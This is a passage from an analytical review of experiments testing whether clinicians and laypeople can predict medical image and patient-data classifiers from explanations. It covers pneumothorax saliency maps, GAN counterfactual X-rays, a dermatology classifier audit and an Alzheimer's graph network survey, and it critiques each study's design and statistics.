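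A third model let the effect of participants' diagnoses on their predictions vary with AlbuNet's label. Predictions were unrelated to participants' own diagnoses when the label was negative, but when it was positive, each extra point in the diagnosis went with 0.37 extra points in the prediction (0.10 to 0.64). For a participant who was certain there was no pneumothorax, a positive label raised the prediction by about 12 points, although the interval of −2 to 27 includes zero. For one who rated a pneumothorax at 50, it raised the prediction by about 31 points.

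Folke and colleagues interpret this as evidence that participants drew on their own diagnosis when AlbuNet was correct but not when it was wrong. Their model doesn't show that, because it compares positive labels with negative ones, and half the labels in each group were wrong. It also fitted the data hardly any better than the second model, and the researchers say they had too few observations for a strong conclusion. If the difference is real, the saliency maps could explain it. A dark map would make AlbuNet's label obvious, while a bright patch would leave participants unsure whether it was large or bright enough for a positive label, and they might then rely on their own diagnosis.

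### What the explanations gave away

Folke and colleagues conclude that their explanations help medical experts predict AI diagnoses. But every participant saw the explanations, so nobody knows how well they would have predicted the diagnoses from the X-rays alone. A comparison group of the same size would have helped only if the effect was large. The participants made 48 correct predictions out of 64, so the comparison group would have had to make 37 or fewer for the difference to be statistically significant.

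The saliency map is a more serious problem. Most saliency maps are estimates that a separate method produces after the classifier has run, and they can look wrong. Crosby, Chen and colleagues applied a common method, Grad-CAM, to a different classifier in *Network output visualization to uncover limitations of deep learning detection of pneumothorax* (2020). In 67% of the pneumothorax cases that the classifier labeled correctly, the areas of high influence on the map did not overlap with the pneumothorax. Either the maps misrepresented the network, or the network relied on something else in the image.

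AlbuNet's map displays the pixel probabilities themselves, from black for 0 to white for 1, rather than such an estimate, and the program calculates the label from those same probabilities. Participants saw this map of the target X-ray before they predicted the label. If the map was all black, the label had to be negative, and if it had a large white patch, the label was almost certainly positive. A person with no medical training could have predicted the label in those cases. This prediction leakage occurs because the map has high explanation correctness for the last step of the calculation.

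The examples made the leakage worse, because the researchers had used AlbuNet's label to choose them. By design, the learner program could recover every target's label with near certainty from the four examples and the target's pixel probabilities. Participants had the same examples and a picture of the same probabilities, so in principle they had enough information to get all eight right. They probably got some wrong because some maps were borderline and people can't fit two curves to four examples by eye. Some may also have ignored a map that contradicted their own reading.

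The map could also have influenced predictions by changing a participant's diagnosis. A resident who had seen nothing unusual might notice a bright patch on the map near the top of the lung, look again and find a faint line there. She would now believe a pneumothorax was present, and might predict a positive label simply because she expected AlbuNet to agree. The statistical models can't rule this out, since they use the diagnosis each participant gave before seeing the map, and the researchers did not ask for another.

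Researchers can avoid these problems by explaining some cases and testing people on others, as Poché and colleagues do. *I-CEE* (2023), a method for non-medical images, selects teaching examples to suit each user's expertise, then measures how accurately the user predicts the model's labels on separate test images, so the examples can't be tailored to the answers. A hospital that wanted doctors to anticipate an AI's output would have to do something similar. It couldn't use Folke and colleagues' method to select examples until the AI had labeled the X-ray, and by then it could just show the doctor the label.

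The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that people with some radiology training, after seeing a few examples, could usually work out the label from a map of AlbuNet's pixel probabilities, even when they had made a different diagnosis themselves. That could help a doctor check an output. When the label is negative, a completely dark map suggests that AlbuNet detected nothing, while a small bright patch at the top of the lung suggests that it detected something but fell short of a threshold, so a doctor who understands the difference would know to look there again. One radiologist interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said that doctors don't need to understand the algorithms, "just where the answers come from", which is roughly this kind of knowledge.

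### Deciding when to certify the AI

After the prediction task, the same eight people judged AlbuNet's outputs on 16 more X-rays, again with equal numbers of each type of correct and wrong label. This time they saw AlbuNet's label. For each X-ray, they decided whether they would certify the AI for similar images, and gave their reasons. Across all participants, this produced 128 decisions:

| AlbuNet's label | Certified | Not certified |
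|---|---|---|
| Correct | 46 | 18 |
| Wrong | 25 | 39 |

Participants certified 72% of AlbuNet's correct labels and 39% of its wrong ones. After adjusting for how readily each person certified labels, Folke and colleagues estimate that the odds of certification were about five times as high when AlbuNet was right (95% credible interval 2.2 to 10.7). They describe this as appropriate trust.

However, participants could have achieved this without understanding AlbuNet, by diagnosing the X-ray themselves and certifying the label if it matched their diagnosis. Their reasons suggest that they mostly did so. In 16 of the 25 cases in which they certified a wrong label, they said they agreed with it, so they had apparently made the same mistake as AlbuNet and couldn't catch it by comparing the label with their own diagnosis.

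The researchers asked six participants whether they agreed with each diagnosis. These six certified an output they disagreed with in three cases and refused to certify one they agreed with in five. If all six answered for all 16 X-rays, certification matched agreement in 88 of 96 decisions.

This close match also makes it possible to estimate roughly what participants would have scored by always expecting AlbuNet to agree with them. They certified 71 of the 128 outputs, so they probably agreed with AlbuNet about 55% of the time. In the earlier task they had predicted 75% of outputs correctly, which is further evidence that they were not just repeating their own diagnoses. The X-rays were different, but seeing AlbuNet's label and map, if it had any effect, probably made participants more likely to agree, which would have inflated the 55% estimate.

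The eight exceptions show more about what participants had learned. Participants who certified an output they disagreed with explained that AlbuNet had got the overall diagnosis right but had been too confident, or not confident enough, about another part of the lung. Some who refused to certify a diagnosis they agreed with wrote that AlbuNet had done badly on a certain type of case, such as lungs that had undergone surgery. Such a belief would help a doctor foresee an error on a new X-ray, but it comes from a handful of comments, and the researchers did not test whether AlbuNet was worse on such lungs.

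The certification task also included the study's only comparison between explanations. For half of the X-rays, participants saw the target's saliency map and four examples with their own maps. For the other half, they saw only the target's map. The researchers paired X-rays that looked alike and had the same type of outcome, then randomly assigned one of each pair to each condition. The examples made no reliable difference to how well participants separated correct labels from wrong ones. However, participants had already seen four examples for each X-ray in the prediction task and may have remembered what they learned, which makes this a weak test of examples. The comparison also couldn't show whether saliency maps help, because both conditions included them.

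### Later studies with clinicians

Folke and colleagues planned to recruit more participants and to design versions for other types of scan and other diseases, such as melanoma and breast cancer. They do not seem to have published results from those plans, and no other researchers appear to have since asked clinicians to predict a classifier's output for a medical image. In the closest later test, from *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians*, clinicians predicted an Alzheimer's disease classifier's diagnosis from a list of patient attributes and were right 35 times out of 55.

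This gap is surprising, because researchers have often tested AI explanations on clinicians. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) found 82 such studies published by May 2024, 27 of which used images. Thirty-three of the 82 assessed understanding in some form, but 17 of these relied entirely on users' reports of their own understanding, which people tend to overestimate. Only two used questionnaires to find out what users believed about how the AI worked. About half of the purely quantitative studies had 16 participants or fewer, so Folke and colleagues' sample of eight was not unusual.

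Most researchers who work with radiologists want to know whether AI improves diagnosis, so they show the AI's output from the start. In *AI Explanation Type Affects Physician Diagnostic Performance and Trust in AI* (Prinster and Mahmood, 2024), 220 physicians read chest X-rays with AI advice and one of two types of explanation. The researchers measured the physicians' accuracy, speed and confidence, and how useful they found the AI. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) used examples somewhat as Folke and colleagues did. For three of the 12 test images, each participant saw the AI's diagnosis with four X-rays on which physicians had confirmed the same condition. The researchers deliberately made the AI wrong on a third of the test images, which would have suited a prediction task well, but they measured diagnostic accuracy and confidence.

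*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) comes closer to examining what radiologists understand about a classifier. Two radiologists rated their confidence in 240 positive outputs, half of them wrong, for six findings including pneumothorax. They rated each output once with ordinary saliency maps and once with a short animation that gradually removed the features behind the classifier's output. The final frame was a counterfactual image, which the classifier would label negative. The animations raised confidence in correct outputs by 0.15 points on a five-point scale but had no significant effect on confidence in wrong ones, which the radiologists still found hard to detect.

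The animations did sometimes show what the classifier was relying on. In one case it had labeled a port, a small device implanted under the skin, as a mass, and the port shrank as the animation played. One radiologist came to believe the classifier was using chest tubes to detect pneumothorax. If so, she could have predicted a positive label for a new patient with a chest tube and no remaining air. The researchers could have tested this by showing her new X-rays without the classifier's labels.

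Other studies of counterfactual images have not tested what clinicians learn from them. In *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023), seven ophthalmologists tried to pick the generated image out of a group of three, which tests only whether it looks real. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) proposes using such images to help clinicians understand how a model fails, but does not test whether clinicians find them useful, which it leaves to future work.

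Clinicians' priorities may be one reason prediction gets so little attention. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) asked six radiologists what makes an AI trustworthy, and they stressed extensive performance testing and justifications for its outputs. Another obstacle is recruitment, which Folke and colleagues blame for their small sample.

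In chest X-ray research, too, a second AI sometimes replaces the human participant. *WeNLEX* (2026) describes a system that writes explanations of a chest X-ray classifier's outputs. To test these explanations, the researchers asked CheXagent, an AI model that interprets chest X-rays, to infer the classifier's labels from the explanation alone, the image alone, or both together. The image-only condition, which the pneumothorax experiment lacked, measures how many labels the observer gets right without an explanation. But CheXagent's score can't stand in for a radiologist's, because two neural networks may well find the same X-rays difficult for reasons that don't apply to a radiologist.

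## Laypeople predicting a pneumonia classifier from altered X-rays

In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked 118 people online to predict whether an AI would find pneumonia on chest X-rays. Only eight reported any experience in healthcare. Some participants saw a saliency map with each X-ray, while others saw a version of the X-ray that a neural network had altered to make the AI change its answer. Those who saw altered X-rays predicted much more accurately. But an altered X-ray reveals most of the answer, so their success is weak evidence that they understood the AI.

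Pneumonia is a lung infection that usually makes part of the lung look cloudy on an X-ray. The AI was a modified AlexNet, an early neural network design for images, trained to tell cloudy lungs from normal ones using 10,403 X-rays from a public competition. The researchers left out X-rays with other abnormalities. The AI classified 91.7% of 2,972 test images correctly. The researchers did not try to improve it because they wanted to explain its errors as well as its correct answers.

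### Altering an X-ray until the classifier changes its answer

A counterfactual image should look as much like the original as possible but receive a different label. Mertes and colleagues made theirs with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two neural networks against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce more realistic images.

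The researchers started from CycleGAN, an existing design with two generators. *G* alters X-rays of normal lungs to show pneumonia, and *F* does the reverse. CycleGAN doesn't need pairs of X-rays that differ only in the disease, which would be very hard to collect. Training adjusts the generators to reduce a weighted sum of four penalties, called losses. In the table, *x* is a normal X-ray and *y* is one with pneumonia. *D*ₙ is one discriminator's estimate of whether an image is a real X-ray of normal lungs, and *D*ₚ is the other's estimate of whether it is a real X-ray of pneumonia. *C* is the classifier's probabilities for normal and pneumonia, in that order.

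| Loss | Formula, averaged over training images | Weight | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | log(1 − *D*ₚ(*G*(*x*))) + log(1 − *D*ₙ(*F*(*y*))) | 1 | The altered image passes for a real X-ray of the other class |
| Cycle consistency | ‖*F*(*G*(*x*)) − *x*‖₁ + ‖*G*(*F*(*y*)) − *y*‖₁ | 10 | Altering an image and then reversing the change restores the original |
| Identity | ‖*G*(*y*) − *y*‖₁ + ‖*F*(*x*) − *x*‖₁ | 1 | An image already in the target class stays the same |
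| Counterfactual | ‖*C*(*G*(*x*)) − (0, 1)‖² + ‖*C*(*F*(*y*)) − (1, 0)‖² | 1 | The classifier gives the altered image the other label |

Here ‖ ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. Cycle consistency has the largest weight. It stops the generator from replacing one patient's chest with another's, because *F* could not then recover the original X-ray.

Mertes and colleagues added the counterfactual loss, the only one of the four that involves the classifier. If *G* alters a normal X-ray and the classifier gives the result a 30% probability of pneumonia, the loss is (0.7 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² = 0.98. At 51% the label has changed, but the loss is still 0.48, and at 90% it is 0.02. The generator therefore learns to keep adding cloudiness until the classifier is nearly certain. The researchers wanted changes that laypeople could easily see, but acknowledged that experts might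 find them exaggerated. They suggested that a target such as (0.49, 0.51) would produce subtler images, but did not test this thoroughly.

On the test images, the modified CycleGAN changed the classifier's answer 94.68% of the time, compared with 37.75% for the unmodified CycleGAN. The modified version changed the answer 99.77% of the time when it clouded normal lungs and 87.19% of the time when it cleared cloudy ones. Making an X-ray resemble the other class was evidently not enough to change this classifier's answer, presumably because the classifier did not rely on many of the differences the unmodified CycleGAN introduced.

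Even when the success rate is high, some visible changes may not have affected the classifier's output. The adversarial loss rewards the generator for making lungs look more typical of the other class, including in ways that are irrelevant to the classifier. If pneumonia patients were more often X-rayed lying down, for example, the generator might add signs of that position, and a viewer could wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on them.

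Other researchers have since built counterfactual images without GANs. *LeapFactual* (2025), for instance, uses flow matching, a newer way of training image generators. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* reports that researchers had tested only about 7% of more than 100 counterfactual methods on users.

### Three explanations for the same 12 X-rays

Mertes and colleagues recruited participants through Clickworker, a site similar to Mechanical Turk, and randomly assigned each to one kind of explanation. One group saw the altered X-rays, and the other two saw saliency maps made by two widely used methods, LIME and LRP.

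LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) divides an image into patches, hides different combinations of them and uses the changes in the AI's score to estimate how much each patch matters. Participants saw the five most important patches. LRP (Layer-wise Relevance Propagation) starts from the AI's output and works backwards through the network, sharing the output among the neurons in each layer until every pixel has a value. The researchers left out negative values, which mark evidence against a label, because people in a pilot study found them very confusing.

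Participants first completed a tutorial and had to pass a quiz on how to read the X-rays and explanations. They then worked through 12 X-rays, three each of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. In each group of three, the AI's confidence was about 0.8 for one image, 0.9 for another and 1 for the third. A slider gradually turned each X-ray into its altered version, or faded in the saliency map. The researchers discarded any prediction that a participant made without moving the slider.

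For each X-ray, participants gave their own diagnosis, predicted the AI's, and then saw the AI's answer. People in the pilot had often projected their own reasoning onto the AI, so the researchers added the question about participants' own diagnosis, hoping it would help them separate their reasoning from the AI's. The article does not report how often participants' predictions matched their own diagnoses, so it is unclear whether this worked.

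### Better predictions, and better descriptions

Mertes and colleagues charted the groups' average accuracy without giving the numbers, so the differences here come from their statistics. The group with altered X-rays scored 1.47 standard deviations higher than the LRP group and 1.55 higher than the LIME group, where a standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary within a group. If scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with altered X-rays would outscore a randomly chosen person with LRP maps about 85% of the time.

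If people guessed on 12 images, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. If participants' scores varied by a similar amount, altered X-rays raised scores by a little over 20 points, or two to three more correct predictions out of 12. This rough estimate doesn't show how well any group did compared with guessing, which would score 50%. The researchers also did not report accuracy separately for the AI's correct and wrong answers.

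Saliency maps probably helped so little because a map may highlight the same area of the lung whichever label the classifier gives. Colin and colleagues suspected the same problem in their experiment with fox images. An altered X-ray shows both the area and what would have to change there for the classifier to give the other label.

After making their predictions, participants described what they thought the AI paid attention to when it found pneumonia and when it found healthy lungs. Two people scored the answers from 0 to 2, giving one point for mentioning cloudiness for pneumonia and one for mentioning clearness for healthy lungs. Vaguer answers about contrast earned half a point. The group shown altered X-rays scored 0.85 standard deviations higher than the LRP group and 0.66 higher than the LIME group. People who had seen saliency maps often named body parts instead. One thought the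 AI focused on the abdomen, and another wrote that it needed "to see the green near the bottom of the chest", apparently mistaking the coloured overlay for part of the AI's input.

These descriptions are the best evidence that participants learned something general about the AI. However, the researchers scored them against what the training labels meant rather than against an independent test of what the classifier used. Hospital X-rays contain many clues besides the lungs. If the classifier relied partly on the edges of the image, some participants who said so were right but received no credit.

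### Confidence and trust

Participants who saw altered X-rays were more confident in their predictions, but only in the correct ones. They were also more confident that they could detect pneumonia themselves with such explanations in future. Nobody tested whether they could, and their confidence would be worrying if it came from an AI that was wrong on half of the X-rays they saw.

The researchers measured trust by asking participants how far they agreed with two statements, "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the AI system". The group with altered X-rays trusted the AI more than the LRP group did, by 0.58 standard deviations, but not reliably more than the LIME group. For the LIME comparison, the article reports a *t* value of −0.29 and a *p* value of 0.07, which are inconsistent because that *t* value would give a *p* of about 0.77. Neither *p* value is statistically significant.

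Mertes and colleagues observe that the LIME group trusted the AI about as much as the group with altered X-rays did, despite predicting it much worse, and that this trust may not have been justified. The trust of the group with altered X-rays may not have been justified either. Participants learned the AI's answers but apparently not the true diagnoses, so as laypeople they had little way to know how often it was wrong.

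The participants who saw altered X-rays may have trusted the AI because its explanations were pleasant to use. They were also more satisfied with the explanations than either other group, and felt less angry and more relaxed than the LRP group. Mertes (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Networks to Improve, to Explain, and to Interact*, suspects that people became frustrated with explanations they did not fully understand.

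### What the altered X-ray gives away

An altered X-ray must look more like pneumonia if the classifier labeled the original normal, and healthier if it labeled the original pneumonia. A participant who moves the slider and sees the lungs become cloudier can therefore conclude that the classifier labeled the original normal.

Participants can use the changes in the X-ray to predict the AI's answer just as well when the AI is wrong. Suppose a patient has pneumonia but the AI misses it. The participant sees slightly cloudy lungs and thinks the patient is ill. When she moves the slider, the lungs become much cloudier, so she predicts "no pneumonia" and is marked correct. She has predicted an error that many doctors would not expect, but she doesn't know why the AI made it and could not predict the next one without a slider. Even someone who didn't know that cloudiness suggests pneumonia could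 learn which change goes with which answer after a few rounds, because the researchers revealed the AI's answer each time.

The saliency map in the pneumothorax experiment leaked the prediction in a similar way, because its brightness revealed the label. The LIME and LRP maps revealed much less, so the three groups had unequal information about the answer they were trying to predict. *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (2026) makes a related criticism of studies that compare interactive explanations with fixed ones, because the interactive version often contains more information. Mertes and colleagues' comparison shows that altered X-rays communicate the AI's answer better than saliency maps do. Altered X-rays may also teach people more about the AI, but the prediction scores can't separate the two effects.

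The study also had no group that saw the X-rays without explanations, so it is unclear whether the altered X-rays made people's predictions much better or the saliency maps confused people and lowered their scores.

A later experiment by the same team included such a group. In *Relevant Irrelevance*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024) asked 131 young adults to predict whether a classifier would label each of eight pictures of shoes "ankle boot" or "sneaker". The classifier was wrong on half of the pictures. Participants who saw counterfactual images did not score significantly higher than those who saw no explanation, and the published effect sizes imply an advantage of only about 0.28 standard deviations.

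That result is hard to explain by leakage, because a counterfactual shoe also reveals the classifier's answer. If the altered picture adds a boot's shaft to a sneaker, the classifier must have labeled the original "sneaker". Perhaps many participants did not make this inference, which requires choosing the opposite of what the altered picture shows. On the X-rays, the slider may have made the direction of change more obvious. Participants could also judge shoes well without help, so they had less to gain from it.

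The shoe experiment also tested "alterfactual" images, in which a generator changes everything the classifier ignores, such as colour and pattern, but keeps the label. Participants who saw these images predicted the classifier's outputs 0.79 standard deviations better than those who saw no explanations. Alterfactual images may reveal the label more directly, because the generator learned to make them resemble shoes with the label the classifier had given. No group was reliably better at identifying which features the classifier relied on.

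To find out what people learn from altered X-rays, researchers would have to test them without those X-rays. Participants could study 12 X-rays with altered versions and the AI's answers, then predict its answers for new X-rays shown alone. A comparison group would study the same 12 X-rays and answers without the altered versions. If both groups did equally well on the new X-rays, the altered versions had only revealed the AI's answers for the X-rays they accompanied. If the first group did better, it had learned something that applied to new patients. Scores on the AI's errors would be especially informative, since looking for cloudiness is roughly how a person would diagnose pneumonia anyway. To predict a false positive, participants would have to know what the AI mistakes for pneumonia, such as a shadow from breast tissue.

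### Dermatologists reading altered photographs

Mertes and colleagues' participants learned from counterfactual images that the AI looked for cloudy lungs, which any radiologist would have assumed. Such images are more useful to experts when they reveal that a classifier relies on something an expert would not consider. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) used them this way to audit five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two of the five, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, were smartphone apps for the public.

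For each photograph, a generator produced one version that the classifier would label benign and another that it would label malignant. Two dermatologists independently compared these pairs in random order, without knowing which version was which. They judged which image looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words. The audit covered thousands of altered images across the five classifiers.

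DeGrave and colleagues also addressed changes that the classifier ignores. The discriminator in the method they adapted compared altered images with real ones that had received the target label, so it rewarded any change typical of that label. Their discriminator compared altered images with all real photographs. The generator still had to make its images realistic, but it was no longer rewarded for changes that did not affect the classifier.

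The dermatologists found many differences they would have expected. The most common in every classifier was the darkness of the lesion, and darker lesions usually went with a malignant label, as they do for dermatologists. But the skin around the lesion also mattered. For the classifiers Scanoma and ModelDerm, visible grooves in the skin favoured a benign label, and Scanoma classified one harmless lesion as malignant partly because the surrounding skin had few prominent grooves. Hair, brown spots and the pinkness of the whole image also affected the classifiers. Co-author Roxana Daneshjou told Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, that one classifier's link between hairiness and melanoma was incorrect.

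DeGrave and colleagues tested the finding about pinkness directly by shifting only the colours of 20,260 photographs and running the classifiers again. Making the images pinker moved Scanoma's outputs towards malignant and moved those of DeepDerm, a copy of a well-known academic classifier, towards benign. DeepDerm's output, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by as much as 0.17 on average. With a threshold of 0.5, a drop of that size would take a lesion from 0.60 to 0.43 and change its label from malignant to benign.

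### Why a dermatologist would not see it coming

DeGrave and colleagues found no dermatological literature showing that dermatologists commonly use these background features as signs. A dermatologist predicting an app's output will probably think about the lesion's colour, border and pattern, so she will make the same prediction for two photographs of the same lesion. But the app may label them differently if one was taken under warmer light. People also adjust for the colour of the lighting without noticing, and a dermatologist who examines the patient in person may never look at the photograph the app received.

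Experience with one classifier can mislead people about another. Someone who has noticed that Scanoma tends to classify pinkish photographs as malignant will make the wrong adjustment when predicting DeepDerm's outputs. A saliency map is unlikely to correct this mistake, because it highlights particular areas of an image, while a colour cast affects the whole image.

ModelDerm's developers had trained it only on ordinary photographs. On photographs taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, it treated darker lesions as more likely to be benign. When choosing the more malignant image in each pair, it agreed with the dermatologists less often than chance, so a dermatologist who expected it to agree with her would have done worse than by guessing. Scanoma agreed with the dermatologists most closely, but some of the other classifiers were more accurate, so the classifier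 that is easiest for a doctor to predict is not necessarily the best one to use.

The dermatologists in the audit could record only differences that they noticed and could put into words, so a classifier might rely on patterns that no human reviewer would list. In the altered images, darker background skin went with malignant labels, especially for a classifier trained only on light skin, but the generators could not separate skin tone from dim lighting. A dermatologist therefore could not tell from the audit whether to expect more false alarms for patients with dark skin, for badly lit photographs or for both.

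*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes a similar approach at Google, in which experts from several disciplines review generated images to identify a classifier's visual cues. DeGrave and colleagues did not ask their dermatologists to predict a classifier's output for an unaltered photograph, so it is unknown whether the audit made them any better at it. To make such a prediction, the dermatologists would have to remember how each cue affects a particular app, notice the cue in a new photograph and judge whether it outweighs the darkness of the lesion.

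## Clinicians predicting an Alzheimer's disease classifier and its reasons

In *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians* (2024), Sule Tekkesinoglu and Sara Pudas of Umeå University asked 11 dementia experts to predict an AI's diagnoses of five patients and name the features behind them. Of their 55 predictions, 35 (64%) were correct. The experts were right nearly every time the AI diagnosed Alzheimer's disease, but did no better than chance on the other patients.

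The AI classifies people as having Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment (MCI) or normal cognition. People with MCI have more trouble with memory or thinking than is normal for their age, but can still manage daily life.

### How the network uses similar patients

The AI receives 13 values for each patient, only three of which come from brain scans.

| Group | Values | Source |
|---|---|---|
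| Demographics | Age, gender | Personal details |
| Medical imaging | Cortical thickness, hippocampus volume | MRI scan |
| Cognitive tests | Memory, executive function, language | Test scores |
| Neuropsychological tests | Geriatric Depression Scale, MoCA, MMSE | Questionnaire and two short tests of thinking |
| Biomarkers | Amyloid, tau, genetic risk score | PET scan, blood test, DNA |

Amyloid and tau are proteins that build up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. The experts saw the 13 values rather than the scans, so the study does not test whether they could predict how an AI classifies an image.

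A graph convolutional network also uses information from similar patients. Each patient is a point in a web of patients, called a graph. Tekkesinoglu and Pudas linked patients with similar scores for memory, executive function and language, and gave each link a weight between 0 and 1, with higher weights for closer scores. Each layer of the network then mixes a patient's values with those of their neighbours:

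*H*′ = ReLU(*D*^(−1/2) *A* *D*^(−1/2) *H* *W*) + *H*

*H* is a table with one row of values per patient. *A* contains the link weights, including a link of weight 1 from each patient to themselves. *D* contains each patient's total link weight, and dividing by its square root on both sides stops patients with many links from getting very large values. Training sets the numbers in *W*, and ReLU replaces negative results with 0. The last layer gives a probability for each category.

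Suppose a patient's hippocampus measures 6.4 cm³ and the patient has two neighbours whose hippocampi measure 5.4 and 5.6 cm³, with link weights of 0.9 and 0.8. If all three have the same total link weight, the mixing step gives (1 × 6.4 + 0.9 × 5.4 + 0.8 × 5.6) / 2.7, or about 5.8 cm³. The average in this dataset was 6.5 cm³ for people with normal cognition and 5.4 cm³ for those with Alzheimer's disease, so the neighbours moved the patient's value towards the Alzheimer's average.

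To reproduce the AI's calculation, a person would need to know about the neighbours as well as the patient. They would also need to know how the developers had defined similarity, or whether the network had learned the links itself, as in *Latent-Graph Learning for Disease Prediction* (2020). The survey seems to have shown the experts only the patient's own values. In a hospital, the graph might also change as new patients joined, which could change the output for a patient whose values stayed the same. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) adds that a network built on a fixed graph can't easily classify a patient who was not in that graph.

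The AI classified 80% of 222 test records correctly. Based on its published precision and recall, it was right on 39 of 41 records of Alzheimer's disease and 79 of 86 of normal cognition, but only 60 of 95 of mild cognitive impairment (MCI). It mislabeled 28 MCI records as normal and seven as Alzheimer's disease. Its accuracy might be lower in practice, because the researchers replaced missing and extreme values with averages from patients who had the same diagnosis, which can't be done for a patient who hasn't been diagnosed yet.

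### Five cases with explanations

The participants, all in Sweden, included geriatricians, psychogeriatricians, general practitioners, neuroradiologists, neuropsychologists and dementia researchers, so some were probably not practising clinicians. The article reports that 42% were over 54 and had more than 11 years' experience. No whole number of people out of 11 gives 42%, but each set of five cases received 55 answers, which confirms that there were 11 participants.

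The survey began with two patients with Alzheimer's disease, two with MCI and one with normal cognition. The AI had classified all five correctly. For each patient, participants studied the values, made their own diagnosis and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's diagnosis with an explanation and judged both.

Tekkesinoglu and Pudas produced the explanations by removing one value at a time and measuring how much the probability of the AI's diagnosis fell. If the probability of Alzheimer's disease were 0.80 with a patient's MoCA score and 0.55 without it, the score's influence would be 0.25. A negative influence means the value counted against the diagnosis. Participants saw the influences as bars of different lengths, along with a written description and a second set of bars for the next most likely category.

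Participants' own diagnoses were correct in 43 of 55 cases. They recognised Alzheimer's disease every time, but also wrongly diagnosed it in nine of the 22 answers about patients with MCI. Doctors usually distinguish the two conditions partly by how well a person copes with everyday activities, which the 13 values did not cover.

In 39 of their 55 answers (71%), participants judged both the AI's diagnosis and its reasons correct. In eight they accepted the diagnosis but not the reasons, and in the other eight they rejected the diagnosis. The AI was right about every patient, so all eight rejections were mistakes, and they all came from participants who had misdiagnosed the patient themselves. Participants seem to have judged the AI mainly by whether it agreed with them. But they accepted its diagnosis in the other four cases they had misdiagnosed, so it may sometimes have changed their minds.

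Experts found the AI's diagnosis and reasons medically convincing 71% of the time, but a later review, *Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025), summarises the study as "Correctness: 71%". Explanation correctness is different, because an explanation could accurately report that the AI relied on a patient's gender and still strike every doctor as wrong. One participant asked, "It is MCI [mild cognitive impairment] because the gender is male?" In this dataset, men accounted for 58% of the MCI records and 47% of the normal cognition records, so the network could have learned to associate men with MCI. An expert who relied on medical knowledge alone would have been unlikely to expect that association.

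### Predicting the AI on five new cases

Participants then saw the values of five new patients, again two with Alzheimer's disease, two with MCI and one with normal cognition. They predicted the AI's diagnosis without seeing its output or an explanation, which avoids the prediction leakage in the pneumothorax and pneumonia experiments. The table compares these predictions with the diagnoses participants made for the first five patients.

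| Correct category | Own diagnosis, first five patients | Prediction of the AI, five new patients |
|---|---|---|
| Normal cognition (11 answers) | 10 normal, 1 MCI | 6 normal, 5 MCI |
| MCI (22 answers) | 2 normal, 11 MCI, 9 Alzheimer's | 13 normal, 9 MCI |
| Alzheimer's disease (22 answers) | 22 Alzheimer's | 2 MCI, 20 Alzheimer's |
| Total correct | 43 of 55 (78%) | 35 of 55 (64%) |

Participants made 35 correct predictions out of 55, whereas random guessing among the three categories would average about 18 and almost never reach 35. However, 20 of the 35 were for the two patients with Alzheimer's disease, whose test scores and biomarkers usually stand out. For the other three patients, participants always predicted either normal cognition or MCI, and were right in 15 of 33 answers. Guessing at random between those two would average 16.5 correct answers, and always answering "MCI" would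 have given 22.

The researchers did not ask participants to diagnose the new patients themselves, so there is no way to calculate how often participants would have been right if they had always predicted that the AI's output would match their own diagnosis. On the first five patients, where the AI made no errors, participants' own diagnoses matched its output 78% of the time. If the new patients were equally difficult, participants would have predicted the AI's output more accurately by giving their own diagnoses.

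But the new patients may have been harder. Participants mistook MCI mostly for Alzheimer's disease in the first set and only for normal cognition in the second, which suggests that the second set's MCI patients had milder symptoms. With two MCI patients in each set, one unusual person could account for most of the difference.

The AI also appears to have been right about all five new patients. Tekkesinoglu and Pudas do not mention any errors, and they score the predictions against the patients' true categories, which makes sense only if the AI's outputs matched those categories. In that case, a participant who diagnosed every patient correctly would have scored 100% without knowing anything about the AI. The survey could not show whether participants could predict the AI's errors, and participants had never seen an error to learn from.

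The survey could even have penalised someone who knew the AI's weaknesses. On the test records, the AI mistook mild cognitive impairment for normal cognition four times as often as for Alzheimer's disease. A participant who knew this might have predicted "normal" for a patient with mild symptoms, as participants did in 13 of 22 answers. The survey would have marked that prediction wrong, because it seems to have included only patients the AI classified correctly. The participants probably didn't know about this weakness, since the AI was right in every example they saw.

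After the survey, participants agreed that the explanations helped them understand how the AI reaches a decision (median rating 8 out of 10), but their predictions for the patients without Alzheimer's disease do not support this. They were more divided about whether they would trust the AI (median 5).

### Expected and actual reasons

For each new patient, participants also wrote down the main features they thought the AI would rely on. Tekkesinoglu and Pudas compared these answers with the AI's explanations, but only for the 35 correct predictions. In the table, each percentage is a feature group's share of the total influence, with a plus sign if the group supported the AI's diagnosis and a minus sign if it counted against it. The number in brackets is how many participants named the group, with the sign they expected.

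| Patient | Demographics | Medical imaging | Cognitive tests | Neuropsychological tests | Biomarkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, MCI | +21% (+1) | −4% (−1) | −11% (+2) | −35% (+2) | +29% (+4) |
| 2, MCI | +<1% (+1) | +23% (0) | +27% (+2) | −29% (+1) | −21% (−1) |
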